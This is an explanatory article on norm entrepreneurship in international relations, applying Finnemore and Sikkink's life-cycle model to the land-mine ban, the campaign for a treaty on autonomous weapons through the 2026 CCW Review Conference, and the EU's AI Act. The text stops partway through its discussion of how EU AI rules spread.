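# Norm entrepreneurs in AI governance: the EU, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and AI safety advocates

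## What is a norm entrepreneur, and how does a new norm take hold?

A norm entrepreneur is an actor who tries to persuade others, above all states, to accept a new norm. A norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as the expectation that armies spare medics or that states let women vote. The entrepreneur may be a single person, a campaign group, an international body or a government. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, by the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), set out the standard version of the idea as part of a theory of how norms emerge, spread among states and come to be taken for granted. Most later work starts from this paper, and the publisher's page listed 3,578 citations to it by April 2024. The European Union, AI safety advocates and campaigners against autonomous weapons each appear to have tried to establish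 norms for artificial intelligence, as earlier norm entrepreneurs did for the treatment of the wounded in war, women's suffrage and land mines.

Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish norms from mere conventions, such as driving on the left, by a quality they call "oughtness": people who share a norm approve of those who keep it and disapprove of those who break it. No norm therefore looks bad to its own promoters. Slaveholders thought slavery appropriate, as did many people who owned no slaves, and the institution depended on that belief. The term "norm entrepreneur" describes what an actor is doing and leaves open whether the cause is good.

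Nobody can observe a shared judgement directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for the justifications states give when they break a norm. A state would feel no need to explain itself if there were no norm. Their example is the United States, which kept giving reasons why it had to go on using land mines in South Korea. At the signing conference for the treaty that banned land mines, the American envoy also explained the country's refusal to sign as though signing were the normal thing to do. According to the Arms Control Association's *122 States Sign Ottawa Landmine Treaty*, the envoy said the United States could sign if it found alternatives to its mines in Korea and to one of its anti-tank systems.

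This test deliberately leaves out compliance. Scholars want to know whether norms change what states do, and if they recognised a norm only where states obeyed it, the answer would be yes by definition. But the test is easy to pass, because a government can readily make an excuse and repeat it for decades. Passing is therefore good evidence that a norm exists but rather weak evidence that it restrains anyone.

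### Emergence

In 1998, Finnemore and Sikkink divided the norm life cycle into emergence, cascade and internalization, each with different actors, motives and mechanisms. In emergence, the actors are norm entrepreneurs and the mechanism is persuasion. The rule that armies treat medical staff and the wounded as neutrals goes back largely to one such entrepreneur, the Genevan banker Henry Dunant. His experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the Red Cross and to promote the first Geneva Convention. Finnemore and Sikkink credit Ethan Nadelmann, who had described this kind of figure in 1990 as "transnational moral entrepreneurs" who practise "moral proselytism".

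The entrepreneur's main tool is framing, which means naming and interpreting an issue so that an audience sees a wrong that needs righting. Opponents of cutting girls' genitals made little progress while they called the practice "female circumcision", because the term linked it to male circumcision, which many people value. They gained supporters after they switched to "mutilation" and campaigned against the practice as violence against women. A new frame nearly always has to displace an old one. Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medics as spoils of war, and suffragists had to convince most women that the vote was in their interest. When existing standards of good conduct stand in the way, entrepreneurs may break them deliberately, as suffragettes did when they chained themselves to fences, smashed the windows of government buildings and refused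 to pay taxes.

Because such acts can lead to prison or ostracism, Finnemore and Sikkink doubt that narrow self-interest explains them. They name three motives. Empathy is an interest in other people's welfare for its own sake. Altruism goes further and means acting for others at the risk of serious harm to oneself. Ideational commitment means promoting a norm because one believes in the values it embodies. They add that many entrepreneurs, like the suffragists, act on a new understanding of their interests rather than against them. Entrepreneurs calculate means and ends as coolly as anyone else, but they aim to change what other people want.

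To persuade people across borders, norm entrepreneurs also need an organizational platform, a body to work from. Some create one, as the founders of Greenpeace did. Others work inside an existing organization that has other purposes, and that organization shapes the norm. Economists at the World Bank, for example, resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. The platform also determines what tools the entrepreneur has. World Bank officials can use money to press a poor state, but a network of NGOs facing a powerful state has only information, moral and emotional appeals, and access to journalists and officials.

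Whatever platform they use, norm entrepreneurs usually have to win over states, which write the treaties and can praise or punish one another. Finnemore and Sikkink think that in most cases an emerging norm needs a place in international rules or organizations before it can spread widely, because written rules define what counts as a violation and how others should respond. They acknowledge exceptions such as women's suffrage, which began to spread quickly before any international rule required it.

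### The tipping point

A norm reaches what Finnemore and Sikkink call its tipping point when enough states have adopted it that others follow without domestic pressure. For the rapid spread that follows, they borrow the term "norm cascade" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They acknowledged that nobody had explained why norms tip or could predict when one would. They tentatively suggested that tipping rarely occurs before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, and that it depends on critical states, those whose refusal would compromise the norm's aim.

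The suffrage figures come from *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (1997), in which Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan studied 133 countries between 1890 and 1990. Twenty states, roughly a third of those then in existence, adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, or about one every four years. The period starts with the Seneca Falls convention, an early meeting for women's rights in the United States. About 48 more states followed in the next twenty years, more than two a year. The cause also seems to have changed. Before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home, but afterwards countries did so without it.

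If twenty states were a third of the total in 1930, there were about sixty states then, yet 68 had adopted women's suffrage by 1950. Some of the late adopters were therefore probably new states. A new state that copies what other states generally do fits the theory, but it is not an example of a government reversing its position. The political scientist Dawn Langan Teele gives a less high-minded explanation for the spread of suffrage. Teele argues that in a plurality of cases, those where women won the vote gradually, politicians in competitive systems backed reform when they expected women to support their party. Teele thinks activism was also necessary, so the two explanations overlap, but the one based on electoral calculation does not require a tipping point.

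By May 1997, 60 states, again about a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines. The Ottawa treaty opened for signature that December, and 122 states signed it on 3 and 4 December, according to *Joining the Mine Ban Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office. Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states "ratified" the treaty that month, but ratification is the separate step by which a signatory binds itself. The official UN treaty record, *Convention sur l'interdiction de l'emploi, du stockage, de la production*, shows only three ratifications that December, by Canada, Ireland and Mauritius. The treaty came into force on 1 March 1999, a date the Arms Control Association explained was set by a rule as six months after the fortieth ratification.

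The slip matters because the one-third figure depends on what counts as adopting a norm. A signature is a public declaration, and a jump from 60 supporters to 122 signatories in seven months does look like a cascade. But Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest, in a footnote, that a treaty's entry into force may be a useful proxy for critical mass. By that measure, the mine ban reached critical mass only after the rush of signatures. United Nations records show that the fortieth ratification, which triggered entry into force, came in September 1998, when well under a third of states had ratified. By the time the treaty took effect in March 1999, more than sixty had ratified, which is about a third. The one-third figure also rests here on two cases, both successes. A proper test would need norms that won over a third of the world's states and then stalled, and Finnemore and Sikkink work through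 no such case.

France and Britain were critical states because they produced land mines, and both decided in mid-1997 to support the treaty. A state that neither made nor used mines would have counted for less. South Africa under Nelson Mandela mattered for its moral standing, especially with other African governments. But the United States, Russia and China all opposed the ban, and Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, points out that the cascade came quickly anyway. Finnemore and Sikkink reply in effect that a cascade needs some critical states, but not all of them. That is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because after any success one can find an important state that joined.

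### Cascade and internalization

During a cascade, the states that already hold the norm largely take over the persuasion, alongside international organizations and campaign networks. They socialize other states through diplomatic praise and censure, monitoring, and sometimes material rewards or sanctions. The Red Cross remained active after governments signed the first Geneva Convention. Its staff helped states teach the new rules to soldiers, collected reports of violations and publicised them.

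Governments give way for reasons tied to their membership in a society of states. They want legitimacy, partly because their own citizens judge them by what other countries say about them. They also want to conform to show that they belong, and their leaders want esteem from others and from themselves. By this point the norm has become part of what it means to be a state, or at least a liberal or European one.

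In the last stage, internalization, people stop discussing the norm. Few people now debate whether women should vote or whether slavery is useful. Professional training and habit sustain the norm, and asking officials why they follow it makes little sense because they no longer seriously consider doing anything else.

The mine ban has stopped short of this. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that even the major non-members largely avoided using anti-personnel mines for a generation, but that Russia has used them in the war in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the treaty, Poland last, in February 2026. The 162 remaining members include Ukraine, which claims to have "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, and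 links the toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines.

This history makes the critical-state hypothesis look stronger than it did in 1997, but the hypothesis needs changing. A norm can cascade without a critical state, and that state's absence can later undo the norm among its neighbours. The history also shows why Finnemore and Sikkink distinguished the existence of a norm from compliance with it. Governments that saw nothing wrong with mines would not bother with formal procedures and justifications, but the five states that left the treaty gave formal notice and argue that they need mines to defend themselves. Ukraine has invoked a legal category that the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow.

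### What helps a norm succeed

Finnemore and Sikkink drew on other people's research to list several conditions that help a new norm take hold. Clear and specific norms do better than vague or complicated ones. Prominent backers help, especially states that others regard as successful models. A norm also spreads more easily if it fits one that people already accept, but somebody has to argue for the connection. The prohibition of chemical weapons, for example, drew on an older prohibition of poison.

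The most specific claim, which Sikkink and Margaret Keck had made earlier, is that norms travel well across cultures if they promote legal equality of opportunity or protect vulnerable or innocent people from bodily harm, especially when a short causal chain connects the act to the injury. The chain is very short when a farmer loses a leg to a buried mine, and *Reversing the Gun Sights* (Price, 1998) found that campaigners used graphic images to emphasize the connection. By contrast, the norm against alcohol never reached a tipping point, even though many of its supporters also campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage. Norms against drinking and smoking gained strength much later, after the public learned about fetal alcohol syndrome and second-hand smoke, which harm bystanders.

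Price himself rejected explanations of this kind in earlier work. Chemical weapons are no more terrible than many weapons that armies use freely, yet only chemical weapons had been prohibited in this way. It seems safest to treat harm to the innocent as something that helps campaigners frame an issue, rather than something that produces a norm by itself. Some campaigners use it well, and others never get the chance to use it.

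### Resistance and the norm antipreneur

Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that a new norm has to compete with older ones and that many fail. Even so, their entrepreneurs come with names, motives and tools, and the people on the other side come with almost nothing. This is the main objection to the model, and Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, develops it at length. Scholars who followed the early models mostly studied norms that had won. These were mostly liberal norms with Western promoters, and the literature drifted into assuming steady progress. Cases in which nothing changed dropped out of sight. (The model also has little to offer on norms that grow out of military practice with no campaign behind them, or on rules that spread because firms want access to a large market.)

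Bloomfield uses the term "norm antipreneur" for an actor who defends an existing norm against a proposed new one, and argues that defenders need a separate term because they have advantages. An entrepreneur must show both that the existing norm does harm and that the new one would work, while an antipreneur needs to defeat only one of these claims. The antipreneur can dismiss the first as alarmist and, if that fails, call the alternative untried. Procedure also favours defenders, because many international bodies cannot change anything without consensus, a large majority or the absence of a veto. Even fairly weak states can therefore block a proposal, or at least stop the build-up of precedents that would turn it into settled practice.

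The dispute over whaling shows how voting rules can favour whoever is defending the existing norm. The International Whaling Commission needs a three-quarters vote to change its quotas. Opponents of whaling brought in friendly states, raising membership from 17 in 1979 to 39, and got the commercial quota cut to zero in 1982. Japan, which had been defending the existing norm, then had to overturn a new one, and the voting rule protected its opponents. Bloomfield estimates that with 89 members split about equally, Japan would need about 45 new allies. The rule implies nearly twice that number, because supporters would have to outnumber opponents by three to one.

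The terms "entrepreneur" and "antipreneur" don't imply which side is morally right. Jose (2017), in *Not completely the new normal*, studied a case in which the usual roles were reversed. After American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, the United States government argued that targeted killing was legitimate, and Human Rights Watch defended the older norms against it. The group failed to stop the practice but won some limits on it.

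Many actors fall between the roles of entrepreneur and defender. Bloomfield describes competitor entrepreneurs, who agree that something must change but want a different new norm, and creative resisters, who concede a little to keep the rest. The defender's advantages depend on there being an established norm. Where none has taken root, Bloomfield accepts that Clifford Bob's model may fit better. In that model, rival entrepreneurs pursue opposite goals and use much the same tactics on each other.

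## Did the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots create a new norm?

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs now called Stop Killer Robots, has helped persuade most governments to say that people should keep control over the use of force, but has not persuaded them to write this into a treaty. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since 2014 states have discussed such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In November 2026 they agreed to continue the discussions for two more years.

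### How the issue reached the agenda

The first warnings came from people who build or study robots. In 2007 the British roboticist Noel Sharkey warned in the *Guardian* that armies were moving towards machines that would decide whom to kill. Two years later he and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The large humanitarian and disarmament NGOs took little notice, because the weapons had no victims yet and the subject sounded like science fiction.

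In October 2012 a group of NGOs agreed to form a coalition. The next month Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them. The coalition launched the campaign in London in April 2013, with Human Rights Watch as coordinator. Soon afterwards Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked governments for a moratorium. By the end of the year the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had agreed to discuss the weapons, and they first met to do so in May 2014. That meeting came eighteen months after *Losing Humanity*, whereas academics had earlier spent five years making almost no progress.

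In *"Lost" Causes*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter (2014) argues that a few well-connected organizations act as gatekeepers, chiefly Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross in this field. Smaller groups, donors, journalists and diplomats start to treat a cause as a real issue when one of these organizations takes it up. If they all pass it over, it usually makes little progress, whatever its merits. The gatekeepers' staff consider whether a cause fits their mandate, whether it can be won, and who is bringing it to them. A handful of professors worried about future robots did poorly on most of these criteria.

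Carpenter's account corrects Finnemore and Sikkink, who treat an organizational platform mainly as something entrepreneurs need and use. The people who run the platform can refuse to back a cause, so an entrepreneur's first audience is often other activists rather than states. The timing fits Carpenter's account well, but one case can't isolate the effect of Human Rights Watch's backing, since armed drones were already controversial and the Pentagon issued its first policy on autonomous weapons in the same week as *Losing Humanity*.

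In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter in which thousands of AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Two years later it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down students. The institute feared cheap weapons of mass killing that anyone could buy, whereas the campaign had mostly talked about civilians in war and the wrong of letting a machine decide to kill.

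### From a ban to human control

The campaign first asked for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using "fully autonomous weapons". The phrase "killer robots" drew attention, but it let governments reply that they had no such robots and no plans to build any, and then argue for years about the definition. In 2013 Article 36, a British NGO in the coalition, proposed "meaningful human control" as a different starting point, which shifted the argument from defining the machine to the person's role. By the end of 2019 the campaign wanted a treaty with a general duty to keep such control, alongside bans on particular systems.

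Most supporters now favour a two-tier approach. In the version the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021, states would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. They would restrict the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long the weapons may operate.

This norm is less precise than a ban, which should count against it if clear, specific norms do best, but it is much harder to oppose. In 2019 the CCW's parties, including Russia and the United States, endorsed principles under which humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Since 2012, American military policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Governments that resist a treaty still feel they must say that people are in charge, which is evidence of a norm by Finnemore and Sikkink's test of justification.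 The norm is thin, though, because each government decides for itself how much judgment is appropriate.

### How many states have adopted it?

If norms tip at about a third of all states, the threshold is 65 of the UN's 193 members. The highest counts come from the General Assembly, which votes on a disarmament resolution twice, first in its First Committee and weeks later in plenary. The figures below give votes for, against and abstaining.

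| Year | What states called for | First Committee | Plenary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A UN report on states' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York, open to all states | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | Completion of draft elements in the CCW | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | A move to negotiations in the CCW | 163–5–9 | Usually votes in December |

All of these votes clear the threshold, but none was for a ban. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), adopted that December, asked the CCW's parties only to work towards finishing a set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) welcomed the first committee vote. The campaign's *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) called the next resolution modest and blamed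 a few highly militarised states for narrowing it. Its *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) gave much the same verdict on the following year's text.

The totals also do not show a cascade. Human Rights Watch (2024) called that year's plenary count a record, but *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* explains that it exceeded the committee's count only because five more states, including Botswana and Grenada, recorded a yes. In 2025 the same text gained eight votes in under four weeks. Changes of that size probably reflect attendance more than conviction. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 states called for an advance to negotiations in October 2026, about as many as had asked for a report three years earlier. This change in what states requested is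 better evidence of a strengthening norm than the totals are.

The United States moved from support to opposition. It voted in favour in the 2023 committee vote, when the five states against were Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). In the December 2025 plenary it voted no, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi, while China abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). India neither opposed the resolution nor abstained that time. In October 2026 the five states against were the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus.

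Support is smaller by stricter measures. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the campaign's own monitoring team, counts 130 states that have at some point expressed general support for a legally binding instrument, or two-thirds of the UN's membership. By September 2026, 76 states had accepted the draft text under discussion in Geneva as a basis for negotiation. That is 39 per cent of UN members, just over a third, and some of the 76 have not said they want a binding treaty. Seventy of the 76 are parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128. The most committed group, which signed a joint statement that Brazil delivered, has 47 members, too few to make up a third of the UN or a majority of the CCW.

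There is no treaty on autonomous weapons for states to sign or ratify. The mine ban treaty was ready to sign within months of a third of states supporting a ban. By the looser counts, support for rules on autonomous weapons passed a third of states years ago. If adopting a norm means accepting an obligation, this norm hasn't begun to tip.

The majority is also not Western, contrary to what critics of the early norm literature would expect. Ingvild Bode found in *Norm-making and the Global South* (2019) that states of the Global South had acted as norm-makers in the Geneva talks rather than as recipients of others' norms. Pakistan was the first state to call for a ban, in 2013, and most of the governments that joined it over the next few years were in Latin America, Africa and Asia. The pattern continued in March 2026, when 26 of the 41 states that backed negotiations on the draft text did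 so for the first time and the African Group made a statement at the session.

### The 2026 Review Conference

A group of governmental experts under a Dutch chair wrote the draft text, starting in 2024. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross committee called the draft an ideal basis for negotiations and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

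The experts held their last session from 31 August to 4 September. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that diplomats doubted it would end in agreement. It did, and the Dutch foreign minister announced a text accepted by all 128 countries. But Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reported that the campaign's director, Nicole van Rooijen, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. The 76 states had endorsed versions from before that session, so they may not all have liked the final one.

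The CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, had to make the next decision. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days in each of two years and a draft protocol by 2028. In a briefing that August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had asked states for a mandate to negotiate a protocol, and the campaign later pressed for a one-year deadline.

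Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning over a dispute with the European Union, which attends as an observer and had used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. The week before, Russia's delegate had complained that the EU was abusing its status to "politicise the discussion", and wanted observers confined to a slot at the end of the day. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the United States objected to those conditions, so the two main opponents of a treaty did not act as a bloc on everything. The conference never formally adopted its agenda, and delegates worked informally all week.

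The fullest account of the drafting is Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. By Thursday evening delegations had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around every operative part of the proposal. "Protocol" became "framework protocol", then "protocol" again, then "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the text still read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia, whose head of delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both were gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. By Løvold's account, the United States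 helped weaken the text during the week, but Russia's objections led to the final cuts.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while allowing that the glass might be half full or half empty. Campaigners dismissed it. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Stop Killer Robots on a "watered-down mandate" and Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, on a fourteenth year of talking. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the conference's president, Julien Thöni, said states would now work out which weapons to ban and which to regulate. But the states had deleted the words that would have committed them to any bans.

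The mandate's wording gives Nakamitsu a little support. Under the 2023 mandate, the experts were to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and now they are to produce the instrument itself. But nobody has settled whether it will be binding, and any single party can still block it, so the campaigners seem closer to the truth.

Russia and the United States both prefer open-ended discussions to negotiations and voluntary guidelines to a protocol. In 2023 Russia argued that a General Assembly resolution would undermine the CCW. That argument is hard to credit, because Russia has since brought the CCW to a halt. Russia had earlier said that rules were premature while no working examples of the weapons existed. The United States made a more substantial case in a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, which argued that existing humanitarian law already applies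 and that autonomous functions can spare civilians by making attacks more accurate. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had similarly argued that machines might one day follow the laws of war better than frightened soldiers do. Even the 2025 resolution acknowledges that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances.

### Why is there no treaty?

The American argument is a problem for the campaign because earlier campaigns relied on harm to civilians. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer (2021), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, argue that the campaign copied past successes that did not fit its own issue. They compare it with the campaigns against blinding lasers, which CCW states banned in 1995, and against anti-personnel mines. Both weapons were identifiable objects that caused injuries anyone could picture. Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that engineers can add to almost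 any weapon. It has great military value, and the harm to civilians depends on how well the technology works, which may improve. Rosert and Sauer recommend basing the case on human dignity, which is firmer ground than civilian casualties, and seeking a rule that requires human control instead of outlawing a category of weapon. They also recommend a change of forum.

The campaign had already begun to act on the first two recommendations when the article appeared. Support has grown since, which is weak evidence for them, but the main opponents have not changed their positions and the United States has hardened its own. Better framing does little to persuade a government that understands the argument and wants the weapons anyway. The advice about the forum looks stronger after November 2026. CCW states last adopted a protocol in 2003, and The Brussels Times reports that nearly 100 countries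 backed negotiations on a binding ban at the conference. That would have been enough support in a body that decided by vote.

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss offered a different explanation in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018). They argued that scholars overlook norms, or standards of appropriate behaviour, that states set when they design, test and use weapons, often without public debate. For example, navies and armies have for decades used air-defence systems that can detect and engage incoming missiles automatically, leaving an operator seconds to approve or veto the engagement. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Armies kept using the systems and kept assuming that an operator with a few seconds to press a button is in control.

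If Bode and Huelss are right, military practice will keep defining what "human control" means during two more years of talks. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in some conflicts, though not widely. But armies can do something habitually without thinking they ought to, and they used land mines for most of a century before the Ottawa treaty banned them. Practice makes a norm harder to establish but doesn't rule one out, and it can't by itself explain why talks failed in a particular week in Geneva.

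The simplest explanation is that the critical states are missing. The governments that refused include some of those most able to build and use these weapons. CNA's *AI arms safety* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel. The CCW is a poor test of this explanation because it works by consensus, so any party, even one with no drones, could have blocked the treaty. Better evidence comes from the treaty's supporters, who could have left at any point and written their own text, as Canada and others did with land mines. Instead they made repeated concessions through the night to keep Russia and the United States on board, which suggests that they too think a treaty without those states would be worth much less.

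Critical states can also shift position in either direction. When the United States voted yes in 2023, it was promoting a rival standard, a non-binding declaration on responsible military use of AI that more than fifty states went on to endorse. In Bloomfield's terms, it was a competitor entrepreneur, but after a change of government in 2025 it became closer to a plain antipreneur. The campaign's framing does not explain that shift, and another election could reverse it.

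Supporters of a treaty now have to decide how long to wait. The head of the Norwegian Red Cross has urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process, modelled on the treaties against mines and cluster munitions. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that the committed states are increasingly ready for such a process but that much depends on what happens in 2027 and 2028. The result might resemble the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which states negotiated by majority under the General Assembly. It had 74 parties by October 2025, none of them a country with nuclear weapons.

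## Is the EU a norm entrepreneur, or does its market do the work?

The European Union has tried to persuade other governments that AI must respect fundamental rights, and in 2024 it wrote that view into the first comprehensive law on AI. Several countries have since borrowed only parts of the law, which fits neither pure persuasion nor the influence of Europe's market. The United States had been moving towards European language on AI ethics but now opposes European digital rules. The EU has also postponed the law's main duties before they applied.

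### From ethics guidelines to law

In 2018 the European Commission, the body that proposes EU laws, appointed 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society to write ethics guidelines for AI. The guidelines came out in April 2019 and were not binding. They required trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and to meet seven requirements: human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. *Digital Sovereignty and the EU's Identity Between Technological Innovation and European Values*, by Coletti, Ducci and Moro, treats the guidelines as central to the European position. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group, complained that under pressure from industry it had dropped its "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should never allow, which had included autonomous weapons.

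Some red lines returned when officials turned the guidelines into law. The experts recommended a risk-based approach in July 2019, and the Commission proposed a "high-risk" category in February 2020. The Commission's draft law of April 2021 included outright bans. The European Parliament and the member governments adopted the AI Act in spring 2024.

The Act treats some uses of AI as wrong whatever their benefits. It bans social scoring, harmful manipulation and, with narrow exceptions, software that infers people's emotions at work or school. For other uses, the duties rise with the risk. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, finds that 44 of the Act's 113 articles deal with high-risk systems, which lawmakers defined mainly by area of use, such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. Companies that supply these systems must identify and reduce risks to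 health, safety and fundamental rights, though they mostly certify their own compliance. People must also be told when they are dealing with a chatbot. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which lawmakers added after the release of ChatGPT.

The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, because member states keep control of those matters. Its risk-management duties will therefore apply to a company that sells software for sorting job applications, but not to one that sells targeting software to an army. The European Parliament called in 2018 for negotiations to ban lethal autonomous weapons, but the Act does nothing to advance a ban.

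### Whose norms are they?

The EU can be a norm entrepreneur itself, or an organizational platform on which others promote their norms. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) cites early findings that civil society groups pressed for fundamental rights in EU policy. It also describes the EU as using its market power to set a global standard. These accounts are compatible, since the EU can be a platform for its own citizens and companies and an entrepreneur towards foreign governments.

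*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 submissions from EU-based organizations to the Commission's 2020 public consultation. Respondents rated the importance of six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping, from 1 to 5. The estimated average was 4.72 for NGOs, 4.54 for academic bodies and 4.18 for businesses. Companies were thus arguing about how strict the law should be, and hardly at all about whether to have one. The ratings may overstate their support, because only interested parties reply to consultations and it is easy to call a requirement important before anyone has drafted it. The gap between businesses and other respondents was wider in countries with stronger AI industries.

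The gap became visible during the final negotiations, when France, Germany and Italy opposed strict rules for the large models on which other AI products are built. In November 2023 they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. In *Strategic Governance and Soft Power*, Sabbaghian and Singh (2025) used policy documents and press reports to study the role of two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, reportedly led Mistral's lobbying, and Aleph Alpha had twelve high-level meetings with the German government between June and November. Sabbaghian and Singh conclude that the firms significantly influenced the outcome.

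Lobbying by AI firms probably did influence policy, but case studies can more easily show that lobbyists had access to officials than that they changed the outcome. The French and German governments already wanted national champions in AI and may have needed little persuading. The firms also got less than they asked for, since the final Act still requires the makers of the most powerful models to test them and reduce serious risks.

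The platform itself may have shaped the norm more than any lobbyist did. Because the Union's strongest powers concern its single market, its lawyers wrote an ethical claim about rights largely as a product safety law. Crum cites the legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu, who argue that product safety law is a poor tool for protecting fundamental rights. If they are right, other countries could copy the Act faithfully and still fail to protect those rights.

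### Three ways a rule can spread

The political scientist Ian Manners introduced the idea of "normative power Europe" in 2002, arguing that the EU influences the world more by shaping what others regard as normal than by military or economic force. This is close to what Finnemore and Sikkink mean by persuasion, but Manners's six mechanisms of influence also include "transference", in which the EU offers material benefits such as trade or aid.

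The Brussels effect, a term from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, works without persuasion. A company that wants European customers must follow European rules, and if making a separate version for everyone else is costly, it follows them everywhere. Governments may then copy the rules. Bradford's best-known digital example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Large technology companies extended its standards to users worldwide, and countries such as Brazil wrote similar laws, partly to keep data flowing to and from Europe.

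Crum prefers a third account, experimentalist governance, which Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed. In this account, nobody is in charge of the rules, and governments face a common problem without knowing what works, so they watch one another and copy selectively. The EU is one participant among several and can expect to copy others as well as be copied.

All three accounts predict that foreign laws will come to resemble European ones, so resemblance alone can't decide between them. Better evidence comes from what people copy and why:

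- If persuasion is at work, foreign officials should accept the EU's reasons, adopt rules that bring them no commercial gain, and keep them when it would pay to drop them.
- If the market is at work, companies should change their products worldwide, and governments that trade heavily with Europe should move first. Enthusiasm should fade if the EU stops enforcing.
- If governments are learning from one another, they should mix elements from several countries, refer to results, and revise their laws as results come in. The EU should do the same.

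### What the studies show

The most direct attempt at such a test is *International Norm Dynamics of AI Ethics* (Harrison 2024), which compared official EU and American documents from January 2018 to August 2023. Harrison used process tracing, which involves setting out events in order and looking for the evidence each possible cause should have left. American policy did move towards the European position. A 2019 executive order dealt mainly with technological leadership, but by January 2023 the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks described trustworthy AI in almost the same terms as the EU did.

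Harrison then considered four possible causes. Harrison found no sign of European coercion and too little evidence that Americans had learned from the EU's results. Harrison accepted emulation, in which officials copy what seems appropriate, and competition, in which they expect an economic advantage, although no American document directly confirmed either.

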